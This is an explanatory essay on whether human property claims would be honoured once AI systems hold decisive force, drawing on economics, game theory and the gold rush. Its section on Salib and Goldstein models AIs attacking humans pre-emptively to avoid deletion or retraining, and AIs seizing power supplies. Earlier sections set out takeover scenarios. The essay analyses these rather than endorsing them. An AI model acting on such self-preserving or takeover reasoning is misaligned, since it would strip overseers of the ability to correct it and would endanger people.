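# Whether property rights would be enforced once AI systems hold decisive force

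## What does it take to enforce a property right, and what would AI change?

A property right is a legal claim to use an asset, keep others away from it, sell it, or collect its income. Much of the world's wealth is held as claims on capital, which are legal rights to an asset or its income, such as shares, bonds, bank deposits and land titles. These claims have value because someone with the power to enforce them will do so if necessary. For nearly everyone today, that enforcer is a state, and owners in countries with working courts can go decades without thinking about enforcement.

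Economists and AI researchers disagree about what would happen to property rights if AI systems became more powerful than the people and governments that now enforce them. They mostly have in mind superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than any human or human organisation at nearly every task. If such systems did almost all the work, many people would have little to sell except what they already owned. Whether their ownership of assets such as shares was still enforced would then matter much more than it does now.

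### From a share to the state's force

Suppose a woman owns a thousand shares in a company that runs data centres, which house the servers AI systems run on. The company owns the servers, the land and the electricity contracts. Her shares give her a vote at its meetings, a portion of any dividend the directors declare, and a portion of whatever remains after creditors are paid if the company closes down. In practice, she holds an entry in a database. Her broker keeps an entry under her name, a central depository keeps one for the broker, and the registrar, the firm that maintains the company's official list of shareholders, keeps one for the depository. If someone erased all of those entries, the servers would keep running as before, but she would have only old statements to show that she had owned the shares.

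Suppose the directors move the data centres into a new firm of their own and leave the old company empty. A shareholder can't take her share of the servers herself, but she can sue on the company's behalf. A judge looks at the register and the transfer documents and orders the directors to give the assets back. If they ignore the order, the court can fine them, freeze their bank accounts, and send officers to take possession of the buildings. If guards turn the officers away, the police come. The army backs the police, though hardly anyone sees it in a commercial dispute.

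Almost no case gets as far as force, because everybody can see that it would end there. The directors settle, and the bank freezes the account because it expects trouble if it doesn't. A very small amount of force can therefore uphold an enormous number of claims, provided people go on expecting the force to be available. A claim's enforcer is whoever can make others honour it, by force or by the threat of force.

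People do every job in this chain, and any of them can refuse. A government that wants to remove a disliked group from the share registers has to find clerks who will delete the names and police who won't intervene. AI could change this by taking over these jobs, so that the register, the court's paperwork and the patrol at the gate all run on software that follows the instructions of whoever controls it. Or AI systems might become powerful enough to ignore whoever does these jobs, human or AI.

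### Protection against a cheat, and against the enforcer

The looting directors are private parties, and so is a supplier who takes payment for ten thousand chips and ships none. The shareholder relies on an enforcer that is stronger than both sides and usually has no stake in the dispute. Lawyers and economists mean this kind of enforcement when they talk about enforcing contracts. There is no obvious reason AI would make it worse. A system that could read every contract and track every shipment might settle such disputes faster and more cheaply than any court does today.

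Enforcement is different when the enforcer itself wants the data centres. To expropriate someone is to take their property without consent or full compensation. When a government does this, the owner has no higher authority to complain to, because the judges are part of the government and the officers who would have to carry out a judgment against it are on its payroll.

Yet governments sometimes lose such cases and give the property back. In April 1952 President Truman seized most of the American steel industry to head off a strike during the Korean War. In June the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do so, and he returned the mills the same day. Truman commanded the largest military in the Western world and the Court had no troops, so something other than superior force made him comply. An account of property under AI has to cover whether whatever made him comply would still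 be present.

Protecting owners from the enforcer itself is the harder problem, and good contract enforcement does nothing to solve it. A register that no thief could alter still doesn't protect owners from the party that runs it. Even if AI agents will need reliable contracts, it doesn't follow that human owners will be safe. An argument for that conclusion must also explain why an enforcer that keeps order among others would restrain itself.

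### Who might hold decisive force

Others can still check today's governments, to some extent, in how they enforce property rights. Voters can remove them, soldiers can refuse orders, foreign powers can retaliate, and lenders can stop lending. If none of these checks worked, an enforcer would have decisive force, meaning enough coercive power that no one else could stop or punish it. Decisive force comes in degrees, and a government can be close to having it at home while being quite weak abroad.

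There are three candidates for the enforcer. The first is a single AI, or many copies of one system acting together, with no rival anywhere near its strength. It might well run on the shareholder's own servers, in which case she would be claiming the machinery the enforcer needs to operate. The second is a state that rules through AI, with machines as its soldiers and officials, under the orders of a government that is perhaps only a handful of people. The third is a coalition of AI agents with different goals, none dominant alone but able together to override any human institution. These agents have to deal with one another, so they would want some settled rules about who holds what, though those rules might or might not cover a thousand shares bought by a human in 2026.

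One of these cases can turn into another, since a state can lose control of its own systems, and members of a coalition can merge or conquer each other. But the shareholder would hope for different things in each case, and an argument that works for one often fails for another.

Her claim might be honoured, lawfully reduced or disregarded. If it is honoured, her entry stays in the register, she receives her dividend, and someone decides any dispute under the rules she bought in under. It might be lawfully reduced if the company issues new shares and hers become a smaller fraction, a legislature taxes capital heavily, or newer firms run by AI outcompete the one she owns shares in. She could then be left with very little although nobody has broken a rule. The enforcer might also disregard her claim without openly seizing anything. Her entry could stay in the register while the servers do something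 else for someone else and nobody answers her letters.

### How the dispute arose

In December 2025 the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, who would own things after full automation. They started from the economist Thomas Piketty's argument that wealth concentrates over the generations without strong redistribution. They think Piketty was wrong about the past, because capital has been useful only in combination with workers. When the rich accumulated machines, returns on machines fell and wages rose, so capital's share of income in developed countries stayed between about 20 and 40 percent. But once robots can do everything workers do, they stay useful however many there are, and their owners' share of income climbs towards 100 percent.

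Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everybody has the same and 1 when one person has everything. For income in the United States before redistribution, it is 0.42. Trammell and Patel suggest that full automation could raise it to about 0.95, even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return. The highest figure on record for any country is South Africa's 0.63 in 2014. Since the rich tend to save more and earn more on their savings, inequality would keep growing from there. Without a steep worldwide tax on capital, the people who were richest at the time of the transition, or their heirs, would eventually own nearly everything. As of 2022, about 42 percent of Americans held no shares.

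Trammell and Patel's essay assumes that property rights would still be enforced but doesn't argue for this. Its stated aim was only to explore what follows if one accepts Piketty's model in a world where capital drives growth. Trammell and Patel mention that a ruling elite with a robotic army could put down a revolution without any popular support, but they treat this as a danger to democracy and don't discuss what it would mean for ownership. They also observe that new technology may let capital work productively in international waters and in space, outside every country's jurisdiction. They see this as a problem for tax collection, but it is just as much a problem for owners, because if tax officers can't reach a data centre, court officers can't either.

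The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz replied within the week. In *Dos Capital* he listed the unstated premises he thought the essay depended on, including that humans remain the main holders of capital and that private property claims "are indefinitely respected at unlimited scale". He said the conclusion follows by basic arithmetic if all the premises are granted, but he saw no reason to grant them. He also wondered in what sense anyone could own a galaxy, since nothing travels faster than light and a demand for payment might take a very long time to arrive.

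Mowshowitz also collected blunter reactions from other people. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn of extinction from AI, compared relying on human property law before a superintelligence to waving a crayoned ownership notice at the sea. Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion forum LessWrong, said that property has not historically been robust to changes of this size. The technology analyst Ben Thompson raised a similar doubt from a more optimistic position in Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*. He found it odd that AI should become so capable and still answer to humans and to property law as understood in 2025. He expected that real abundance would change how people think about property in any case.

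Yudkowsky's image correctly conveys that a legal document has no force of its own, but it establishes less than it seems to. Unlike the sea, an AI that trades with other AIs might have a use for property rules. Habryka's remark is a historical claim that can be checked, and the record is more mixed than the remark suggests.

The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit objected at greater length in a comment on Trammell and Patel's essay. Kulveit argued that human control of the state has never rested on economics alone. It also depends on humans making the state's decisions and staffing its security forces, on the possibility of revolt, and on formal mechanisms such as elections. AI would weaken all of these at roughly the same time as it removed the value of human labour. In the shareholder's chain, the clerk and the deputy who might have balked would be gone around the time dividends became her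 only income. Kulveit's other main point was that AIs would probably end up owning most capital anyway, so the shareholder could lose out even if every law remained intact.

Heavy taxation complicates the question of whether property rights are being enforced. Trammell and Patel want to tax capital heavily, and they consider forcing the very rich to spend a minimum amount, with the state confiscating whatever they fail to spend. Mowshowitz called aggressive wealth taxes the central "nice" case of not respecting private property. An owner who loses nearly everything to a tax passed by a parliament may not much care whether the loss was lawful. But its lawfulness helps predict what comes next, because a government that still goes through parliament is still under some restraint.

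### Why the question is live

In November 2026 people who build the most capable AI systems argued publicly about whether humans should hand decisions over to superintelligent ones. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo 2026) described a vision common in San Francisco, "handover", in which humanity gives an AI control of its future and lives on in comfort. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills 2026) reported that some employees of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, expect to hand over authority and often think it right. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that it was absurd to suggest he favoured surrendering human free will. He wants AI to stay subject to legitimate democratic processes, and he distinguishes letting AI govern from letting it finish a task, according to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over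 to AI* (Castro 2026). Sam Altman, who heads its rival OpenAI, called a gradual handover a terrible idea. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed that handover was a bad plan but thought every alternative he had seen was worse or unstable, except not building superintelligence.

In that quarrel, Mills recalled a 2024 essay in which Amodei sketched one possible economy, where AI systems distribute resources according to what they think it makes sense to reward in humans, perhaps on principles derived from human values. In such an economy, the value of shares would depend on how much the systems decided to reward people for owning them.

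### Two positions

Some people think property law would survive the loss of human power because powerful agents need it to deal with one another. The economist Robin Hanson has long argued along these lines. Guive Assadi, interviewed on the AI safety research podcast AXRP (*Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, 2026), thinks AIs would keep property secure even for humans who lived on income from property and did no work. His reason is that expropriating them might upset capital markets in general.

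The opposing view is that a property claim lasts only as long as the enforcer chooses to uphold it. If others can punish the enforcer, they can give it reasons to uphold the claim. Once it holds decisive force, they no longer can, and the owner depends on what the enforcer wants. Both sides accept that the shareholder couldn't defend her data centres herself. They disagree about whether an enforcer that could seize them with impunity would have its own reason not to.

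## Why do those who could take property often leave it alone?

Economists and philosophers have studied this question in mining camps, royal courts and animal territories. Their answers depend a good deal on whether the owner and the potential taker are about equally strong.

### Rights that follow force

One answer is that people leave property alone when they expect to lose a fight over it. The economist John Umbeck based this explanation on the California gold rush. Gold was found there in January 1848, nine days before the treaty that transferred the territory from Mexico to the United States. In February the military governor, Colonel Mason, abolished the Mexican mining laws and put nothing in their place. Many of his soldiers, who earned $7 a month, deserted to dig for gold. Nearly 10,000 people mined on public land that year, with no law about who could dig where and no one able to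 enforce one. Almost all of them carried guns, yet Umbeck (1977), in *The California Gold Rush*, found reports of very little violence.

In the first season of the California gold rush, there was so much good ground that a miner who found a spot taken did better to walk upstream. That changed when crowds arrived in 1849. The miners of each district met, elected a chairman and voted on how large a claim each could hold. As long as a man kept working his claim, the others would help him drive off intruders. One holder posted a notice claiming fifty feet of the gulch under district law, "backed up by shotgun amendments". Within a year or two the richer claims were selling for thousands of dollars, so buyers must have expected to keep them.

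Umbeck (1981) argues in *Might Makes Rights* that an agreement about property lasts only if each party gets at least as much from it as he could get by fighting. The mining camps fit this rather well. If the miners were about equally good with guns, a majority vote was an easy way to find out who would win a battle. On one river bar, newcomers without claims came to outnumber the claim holders and voted to cut every claim to forty feet. The holders had to accept this.

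John Sutter, who owned the sawmill where the gold was found, had even less means of enforcing a claim. Mason had refused him a title to the land, and he had no troops. Citing an agreement with the local Indians, he asked miners for up to half of what they found, and some of them paid. He later lowered this to a third. In the summer of 1848 a party from Oregon refused to pay anything, which ended the arrangement. Umbeck's theory explains why the payments stopped, but it less easily explains why anyone paid at all.

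In *Equilibrium in the Jungle*, Piccione and Rubinstein (2007) modelled an economy with no property rights, in which everyone knows who is stronger than whom and a stronger agent can take anything a weaker one has without any loss to itself. Suppose three people want three houses. The strongest takes the one she likes best, the second takes his favourite of the other two, and the third gets what is left. Nobody now wants a house that they are able to take, so nobody takes one. Piccione and Rubinstein call this a jungle equilibrium. They proved that one always exists and that, under fairly standard assumptions, it is Pareto efficient, meaning that no rearrangement would help one person without hurting another.

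The weakest of the three people in Piccione and Rubinstein's jungle keeps his house only because the other two prefer their own. Property there may look secure, since everyone stays in their own house and nobody fights, but he will have to move if the others' tastes change. He has somewhere to live because Piccione and Rubinstein assume that each agent can consume only so much. They acknowledge that otherwise the strongest would end up with everything.

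Even the leftovers become less certain once the agents have to produce things, because the strongest may have several ways of making all it wants and no reason to choose the one that leaves the most for everybody else. Nobody in the jungle owns anything, including shares, so Piccione adds that it isn't clear how firms would operate there.

Rubinstein describes the model as partly a rhetorical exercise, meant to make economists uneasy about praising markets for being efficient when the jungle is efficient too. Its assumptions are deliberately extreme. The strong lose nothing by using force, and the weak can't band together. Houba, Luttens and Weikard (2017), in *Pareto efficiency in the jungle*, found that the strongest-first outcome isn't the only possible one under slightly looser assumptions about what agents want and can consume. They trace this to the rule that a stronger agent robs only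 one victim at a time. In real life, fighting hurts even the winner, and weak people do band together.

### Property as a convention

The miners who paid Sutter may each have assumed that the others would go on paying. David Hume explained property in general this way in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). On his account, I leave your goods alone because it suits me to, provided you leave mine alone, and you reason the same way about me. Hume compared us to two men rowing a boat, who fall into a common stroke without having promised each other anything. Game theorists call this a coordination equilibrium, in which each party keeps to a pattern because it expects the others to.

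This leaves open which pattern people will settle on. Hume thought the choice depends largely on the imagination, which links a thing to whoever has it now, had it first, or has had it longest. Thomas Schelling gave the idea its modern form in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He asked people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York if the two had not arranged a place or time. More than half chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Schelling called such answers focal points, meaning the ones people expect each other to choose when several would do. A rule or dividing line can also be a focal point, which is why a river makes a good border even if a line two miles further east would be fairer.

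Focal points were common in the gold fields. In 1849 a tool left in a hole meant that someone was still working there, and miners respected this although nobody had decreed it. Their written rules borrowed from existing ones. *Gold Rush Legacy* (Clay and Wright 2012) traces the codes partly to Spanish and Mexican mining law, under which discovery gave a title and work preserved it. The miners also drew on the American squatters' principle of first come, first served. Strangers from several countries could agree on these rules quickly because many of them had encountered similar rules before.

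A simple game shows why such a convention can hold without police. Biologists devised it to explain why animals often settle disputes without serious injury. Two animals meet over a prize worth 4 points. A Hawk always fights, and the loser of a fight is injured and loses 6 points. A Dove gives way to a Hawk and splits the prize with another Dove. When two Hawks meet, each has an even chance of winning 4 or losing 6, so each averages −1. Against a Dove, a Hawk gets the full 4. A Hawk therefore does better than a Dove when the others are Doves, but worse when the others are Hawks, because a Dove walks away with 0. The population settles at two-thirds Hawks, where both types average about 0.67 points.

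A third strategy, which biologists named "bourgeois", is to fight as the owner and yield as the intruder. When two bourgeois players meet, the owner keeps the 4, the intruder gets nothing, and neither gets hurt. If each animal is the owner half the time, each averages 2. A Hawk among bourgeois players wins 4 as the owner, but as the intruder it has to fight, for an average of −1. Its overall average is 1.5, less than the 2 it would get by following the convention, so the convention holds.

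The convention holds even for an animal that never owns anything and doesn't expect to benefit from it. An intruder facing an owner who will fight can expect −1 from attacking and 0 from leaving, so it leaves. But the convention depends on the risk of serious injury. If losing a fight took away only 3 points, a Hawk among bourgeois players would average 2.25, more than the 2 they average against each other, and the convention would break down.

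A population in which intruders fight and owners yield would be just as stable as one in which owners fight and intruders yield, with exactly the same payoffs. Something outside the game therefore has to lead everyone to expect the owner to fight. Cato Unbound's *A Positive Account of Rights* (2010) attributes this expectation to commitment. People are willing to bear unreasonably large costs to defend what they regard as theirs, and peace lasts as long as two people seldom regard the same thing as theirs. Medieval Iceland ran a legal system on this basis. Its courts had no officers to carry out their judgments, so a plaintiff who won had to enforce the verdict with the help of kin and allies.

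There is some evidence that evenly matched people leave each other's property alone. *Real Property, Spontaneous Order, and Norms in the Gold Mines* concludes from eyewitness accounts that order in the diggings depended on the reasonable prediction that other claim holders would defend their rights, not on shared moral norms. Edwards and Robinson (2019), in *You gotta fight for your right*, studied the Homestead Acts, under which the American government gave out frontier land and left settlers largely to defend it themselves. They found that more homestead claims brought more homicides, but the increase was too small to matter much.

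Clay and Wright think Umbeck made the miners' claims sound safer than they were. Of the 52 mining codes from 1850 to 1852 that they collected, 42 required the holder to keep working the claim. At Jackass Gulch, once there was enough water, a holder who was away for five days without a good excuse forfeited his claim. Miners usually got a claim by taking over one that somebody had let lapse, which they called claim jumping, and the codes gave at least as much space to the holder's duties as to his protection. Latecomers could vote at the meetings and wouldn't have supported a rule that locked them out for good. So the convention that kept the peace generally protected holders only while they worked their claims.

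### When one side always wins

The Hawk-Dove game assumes that the two animals are equally likely to win. If the intruder instead always wins, and the fight reduces its payoff by 0.5, it gets 3.5 by taking the prize and nothing by leaving. The owner's readiness to fight no longer deters the intruder, and an owner who fights loses the prize and is injured too. Hume's bargain also fails, because the intruder has nothing to fear from the owner and so gains nothing from the owner's restraint.

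In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume imagined a species of rational creatures living among humans, but so much weaker that they could never resist us or make us feel their resentment. He thought humanity would oblige us to treat them gently, but justice would not restrain us, and they could hold no property rights against us. They would have to give up at once whatever we wanted, so their possessions would depend on our kindness.

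Third parties could restore the convention by punishing the intruder. If taking the prize gains the intruder 3.5, the convention holds again once the intruder's expected loss from their reaction exceeds that gain. It would be enough for eight neighbours to stop trading with the intruder, if it lost 0.5 from each, or for the intruder to face a 40 percent chance of a punishment that sets it back 10. Neither calculation depends on the owner's strength, but the neighbours now need a reason to act.

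Most societies are closer to this unequal case than to the gold fields, because they train and pay people to fight. Barzel (2001), in *Power, Violent Conflict, and Political Evolution*, agrees with Umbeck that individual power determines who gets what at the beginning. But he argues that once some people specialise in protection, each protector is stronger than the people he protects, and they have to find some way to stop him from making himself their master. As wealth accumulates, the power of organisations becomes more important relative to physical strength. Nobody can rob a country alone, so a ruler who wants to do it needs other people to help, or at least to stand aside.

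### How third parties restrain the strong

Suppose a king needs the support of either his merchants or his farmers to stay in power. If he seizes the merchants' ships and both groups resist, he falls. If only the merchants resist, they lose their ships and also suffer the losses of a failed revolt. Neither group wants to resist alone, so each group's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, analyses respect for citizens' rights as this kind of coordination problem. A government keeps within its limits when its officials expect to lose more than they gain by overstepping them.

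The citizens also have to agree on what counts as overstepping. The farmers may see the seizure of the ships as theft, or as a tax that the merchants deserved, and a clever king will encourage the second view. If he also offers the farmers a share, they are better off letting him rob the merchants, and that outcome can be stable too. Weingast thinks citizens have trouble escaping from it through separate, uncoordinated decisions, because the two groups have different interests. It helps if both sides have agreed in advance on clear limits, such as those in a written constitution or a pact between elites. He applies the idea to England's Glorious Revolution, among other cases.

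A clear line still doesn't explain why farmers should risk anything for somebody else's ships. In 2012, Gillian Hadfield and Barry Weingast published a model of this problem. A seller deals repeatedly with two buyers and can sometimes save money by shortchanging one of them. Only a boycott by both buyers will deter the seller, but each buyer loses something by boycotting, and neither cares what happens to the other. Each also has a private sense of what counts as bad service, which the other can't check.

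The buyers first need someone, such as a court, a merchant guild or the village elders, to say publicly which acts are wrongful. That body doesn't need any force of its own. Hadfield and Weingast write in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* that people can coordinate punishment only if they share a scheme for deciding what deserves it. The buyer who hasn't been wronged then joins the boycott out of self-interest, because if she stayed out, the other would conclude that the arrangement had ended and wouldn't help her if she were wronged later. Joining is worthwhile for her only if the rules are general and stable enough that she can expect them to protect her, and open enough that her own complaints get a hearing. *The logic of commitment* similarly argues that citizens can commit themselves to upholding a whole legal system when it treats them as equals.

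The boycott in the 2012 model fails if either buyer stays out. If there were a third buyer who bought too little to affect the seller, the first two could ignore her complaints and still protect themselves. They would have a selfish reason to defend her only if they took her mistreatment as a sign that they might be next.

These accounts treat the ruler or the seller as a single actor, though a real king can't seize a ship by himself. In *The Republic of Beliefs* (2018), the economist Kaushik Basu focused on the people who carry out the orders. Economists usually treat a new law as if it changed the price of doing something, so that a driver slows down because speeding now carries a fine. But a police officer has to write the ticket, and passing a statute doesn't give her any powers or desires that she lacked the day before. She writes it because she expects trouble from her superior if she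 doesn't, and her superior is in the same position with somebody else. Basu therefore treats the people who enforce the law as players in the game, like everyone else. On his account, a law is ink on paper, and it works as a kind of focal point by changing what all these people expect of one another.

Hume wrote in a 1741 essay that a sultan of Egypt might drive his unarmed subjects like animals, against their will, but had to lead his own guards by their opinion. If enough guards expect the others to refuse an order, refusing becomes fairly safe. Dragu and Polborn (2013) extend this reasoning to administrators whom a government orders to violate people's rights. If everybody knows the law, and knows that everybody else knows it, each official can better guess how his colleagues will respond to an illegal order. Publicising laws that protect people's rights can therefore, on its own, make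 a government more likely to obey them.

President Truman may have given back the steel mills in 1952 because he couldn't run a steel industry alone, and once the Supreme Court had ruled, the people he needed could expect one another to treat the seizure as over. Such expectations can support a seizure just as well. A clerk who is told to strike a disliked group from the share register, and who expects every other clerk to comply, has little to gain by refusing.

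### What this restraint depends on

None of this helps an owner who faces a stronger party with no one else around. It works only if others can hurt the taker and are expensive to buy off. In Piccione and Rubinstein's jungle model, agents can't form coalitions, so the strongest has no one to fear. A ruler without rivals might still hold back in the hope of collecting more tax later, as Mancur Olson argued about what he called the stationary bandit, but the ruler chooses that restraint and no one else enforces it.

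Other parties will protect a victim's property only if they have a stake in what happens to that person. In April 1850 California began to charge every miner who wasn't a citizen $20 a month for the right to dig. This was close to selective enforcement, in which a group's members have secure property and outsiders do not. Miners had restricted foreigners too, in eight of the 52 codes that Clay and Wright collected. Newspaper editors opposed the tax, as did merchants, who made their living from a busy mining industry. The legislature repealed it the following year, then brought it back in 1852 at $3 a month. The merchants' interest was apparently enough to make the tax bearable, though foreigners still had to pay for something that citizens got free.

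The third parties also have to agree on who the owner is, and they can change their minds. In December 1850 the miners of the Gold Mountain district adopted a code that let holders leave their claims until April without working them or even leaving a tool behind. The next version required holders to record their claims with the district by October 1851 or forfeit them. If a holder missed that deadline, the neighbours who would have helped him drive off an intruder the previous winter no longer had reason to regard him as the owner.

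## Would trade with humans give AIs a reason to keep contracts?

An owner who has no allies and can't resist a stronger party may still have something that party wants to buy. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, the law professor Salib and the philosopher Goldstein (2026) base a case for peace between humans and AIs on this possibility. They propose giving capable AIs the right to make contracts, hold property and sue, and argue that humans should want this for their own protection. Their main concern is preventing war, but an AI with a lasting reason to trade would also have a reason to pay what it owes and let its trading partners keep what they have.

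Salib and Goldstein consider AIs that can plan ahead, have goals at least partly different from human ones, and are roughly as capable as humans, within a wide margin. Humans couldn't reliably control such AIs, and the AIs couldn't count on winning a war. Salib and Goldstein accept that rights would make no difference to an AI that could defeat humanity with almost no loss to itself and needed nothing from it. So their argument applies before any AI holds decisive force, and can apply afterward only if AIs still want what humans supply.

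### Why both sides would attack

Under present law, an AI is the property of the company that made it, which may retrain or delete it at will. The company has good reason to do so when the AI's goals differ from its own, since a replacement whose goals are closer to the company's is worth more. If the AI resisted, the police and the courts would side with the company. An AI that foresaw this would want to attack the company first, along with everyone who might help it. A partial attack would only provoke retaliation, so each side would try to remove the other permanently.

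Salib and Goldstein put the choice into a table. The AIs' payoff comes first in each cell and the humans' second, in arbitrary units.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore AIs |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000; 1,000 | 5,000; 0 |
| AIs ignore humans | 0; 5,000 | 3,000; 3,000 |

If humans attack, the AIs get 1,000 if they attack too and nothing if they don't. If humans leave them alone, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by not attacking. Attacking gives the AIs more whatever the humans do, and the same is true for the humans. In this prisoner's dilemma, both sides attack and end up with 1,000 each, when they could have had 3,000 each. Threatening the AIs with punishment doesn't help, because they already expect deletion.

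A law against mistreating AIs, which might seem a simpler remedy than property rights, could stop companies from deleting an AI but still let them make it work for them all day.

| | Humans exploit AIs | Humans ignore AIs |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000; 1,000 | 5,000; 0 |
| AIs obey | 1,500; 3,500 | 3,000; 3,000 |

The AIs now do better to obey than to fight, and the humans do better to exploit them than to leave them alone, so there is no war. Salib and Goldstein consider this peace fragile. To keep the AIs from attacking, the law has to move more than 1,000 units from humans to AIs, yet leave humans with more than the 3,000 they would get by ignoring the AIs. That is possible when a one-sided attack is worth 5,000. If it were worth 3,999, the original game would still be a prisoner's dilemma, but no transfer could meet both conditions. And since everything the AIs gain from such a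 law is taken from humans, the AIs would expect humans to repeal it eventually. Humans would even put themselves in danger by leaving the AIs alone, because the AIs could then gain by attacking.

### What repeated trade changes

A sale poses the same dilemma on a small scale. A buyer who already has the goods gains by not paying, and a seller who already has the money gains by not delivering. If neither can trust the other, they don't trade. A contract lowers the payoff from cheating because the victim can sue. In each pair of payoffs, the buyer's comes first.

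| | Without a contract | With a contract |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer pays, seller delivers | 3; 3 | 3; 3 |
| Buyer takes the goods and doesn't pay | 5; 0 | 2; 2 |
| Seller takes the money and doesn't deliver | 0; 5 | 2; 2 |
| Neither performs | 1; 1 | 1; 1 |

Humans and AIs couldn't use a contract to rule out war, since the loser would have no court left to sue in, but they could use contracts for ordinary sales, such as computing time in exchange for help with a vaccine. To benefit from these sales, AIs would also need the right to own property and the right to sue over damage. Without a right to property, an AI could lose its earnings to its maker as soon as a customer paid. Without a right to sue over damage, it might have to accept bad terms from anyone who threatened to smash its hardware. Unlike a ban on mistreatment, these rights can leave humans better off too, because in a voluntary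 sale each side gives up something it values less than what it gets.

Each completed sale earns both sides 3, and they can trade again the next day, whereas an attack ends the trading. After 1,667 sales each side has earned 5,001, slightly more than it could have got by attacking. The table for humans and AIs, with the AIs' payoff first again, becomes:

| | Humans attack | Humans trade |
|---|---|---|
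| AIs attack | 1,000; 1,000 | 5,000; 0 |
| AIs trade | 0; 5,000 | over 5,000; over 5,000 |

Peace is now an equilibrium, but so is war, because a side that expects an attack still does better to attack. When trade is worth only 5,001, a one-in-a-thousand chance that the other side will attack is enough to make attacking the better choice. When trade is worth 6,000, after 2,000 sales, trading remains the better choice until the chance of an attack reaches one half. Salib and Goldstein expect the gains to be much larger than that. They also think humans should grant the rights early, while AIs are still weak, to show that humans intend peace and to make the law a focal point.

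This arithmetic overstates the case for trade. In the model, a party that attacks ends up with 5,000 in total, however much it has already earned. A real attacker would presumably keep its earlier earnings too, so only future sales would give it a reason to wait. With 1,000 sales left, worth 3,000, it would gain more by attacking. The model also ignores discounting, the tendency to value later gains less than present ones. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally just mean more rounds of trade, but that is true only of very patient traders. If each sale counts for 0.1 percent less than the one before, an endless series of sales is worth only 3,000. Trade is worth more than an attack only if the rate is below 0.06 percent a round. A victorious AI could also put the captured factories and chips to work, so trade would have to bring it more than it could produce alone with everything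 humans own.

Some evidence suggests that trade discourages violence between people. Salib and Goldstein cite research showing that Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. They also cite an experiment in which Israelis who got the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. These findings are weak evidence about how a party would act if it could do all of the other's work itself.

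### Would AIs go on wanting what humans supply?

AIs might trade with humans just for their resources, but Salib and Goldstein concede that this trade would end. Once the AIs had bought whatever land, chips and power stations they could use better than humans can, peace would depend on whether they still valued human work. The argument therefore offers little to a rentier, someone who lives on income from property and supplies no work. The shareholder could sell her thousand shares to an AI, but then she would have nothing left that it wanted. Assadi's version avoids this difficulty because it rests on what AIs need from one another.

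Human work could keep some value even if AIs were better at all of it, because of comparative advantage, which depends on what each party gives up by doing a job. In Salib and Goldstein's example, Alice is a tax lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. Betty, an accountant, needs a full hour and charges $300. Doing the return herself would cost Alice $500 in lost fees, so she saves $200 by hiring Betty. In the same way, an AI that cared above all about finding prime numbers might pay people to maintain its servers because it would rather not use computing power to steer a repair robot. The better it became at finding primes, the more of them it would give up by doing the maintenance itself, and the more it could afford to pay people.

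Kulveit, who also criticised Trammell and Patel's essay, objects that an AI which can be copied doesn't face the usual opportunity cost. Alice hires Betty because there is only one Alice. Suppose Alice could run a copy of herself for $20 an hour. The copy would finish her tax return in half an hour, for $10, so Betty could charge no more than $10 for the hour she takes to do it. Betty would still have a comparative advantage, in the sense that Alice would hire her at some price, but Betty might not be able to live on that price.

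Restrepo (2025) reaches a related result in an economic model where computers can do all valuable work. As computing power grows, wages approach the value of the computing power needed to reproduce what a person does, and labour's share of total income falls to zero. People might still earn a decent living if computing power stayed valuable. But Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* argues that if production needs something that investment can't quickly expand, perhaps land, each additional worker, human or artificial, adds less to output, and pay could fall below what it costs to keep a person alive. *On comparative advantage and AGI* observes that people still keep horses, but far fewer than before the car, and mostly for entertainment.

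Salib and Goldstein anticipated the point about copying. They reply that a copy needs hardware and electricity to run, so AIs will still be short of something, and the outcome depends on which resource is scarce. If AIs are short of chips, they have reason to hire people, who can live without chips and would work in exchange for energy or medicine. If AIs are short of energy, people compete with them for it, and the AIs would do best to seize the power supply and let humans starve. A very capable AI might end the energy shortage by building fusion reactors, which is one reason Salib and Goldstein are fairly hopeful, but it might equally solve the chip shortage first. Their reply shows that copying needn't make human work worthless, but it gives no particular reason to expect that chips, rather than energy, will be the scarce resource.

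In *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, a 2025 episode of AXRP, Daniel Filan pressed Salib on low wages and suggested that an AI might find it harder to explain a job to a human than to do it. Even sweeping a server room could be hard to delegate if the equipment was delicate enough and every part needed a different broom. Salib agreed that both problems could arise, and that an oversupply of workers could push pay almost to zero. He said his argument works only if it isn't obvious that humans will soon have nothing left to sell.

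In the discussion of *AGI will not make labor worthless*, one contributor expects humans to control the wealth that AI creates and to spend it on human pursuits. That spending could support wages, but the prediction can't show that AIs would have a reason to keep contracts, because the contributor assumes that humans will still own the wealth.

An AI that benefits from human work also doesn't have to pay for it, since it could force humans to work. Salib and Goldstein's table on mistreatment includes humans exploiting obedient AIs, but they never give AIs the matching option. Salib told Filan that the United States faces no serious military obstacle to seizing Guatemala's natural resources, yet it buys Guatemalan coffee instead. This is a fair example of a strong party that prefers to trade, but American leaders also have to think about voters and other governments, so it is hard to say how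 much of their restraint is due to the benefits of trade.

### When one side is growing stronger

Even if both sides gain from trade today, they have to consider how they will deal with each other later. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) examines why states fight when a deal would leave both better off. One of his answers is that a rising state can't make a credible commitment, meaning a promise it will later have reason to keep or be forced to keep. Whatever it promises now, it will be able to demand better terms once it is stronger, so its rival may attack before then.

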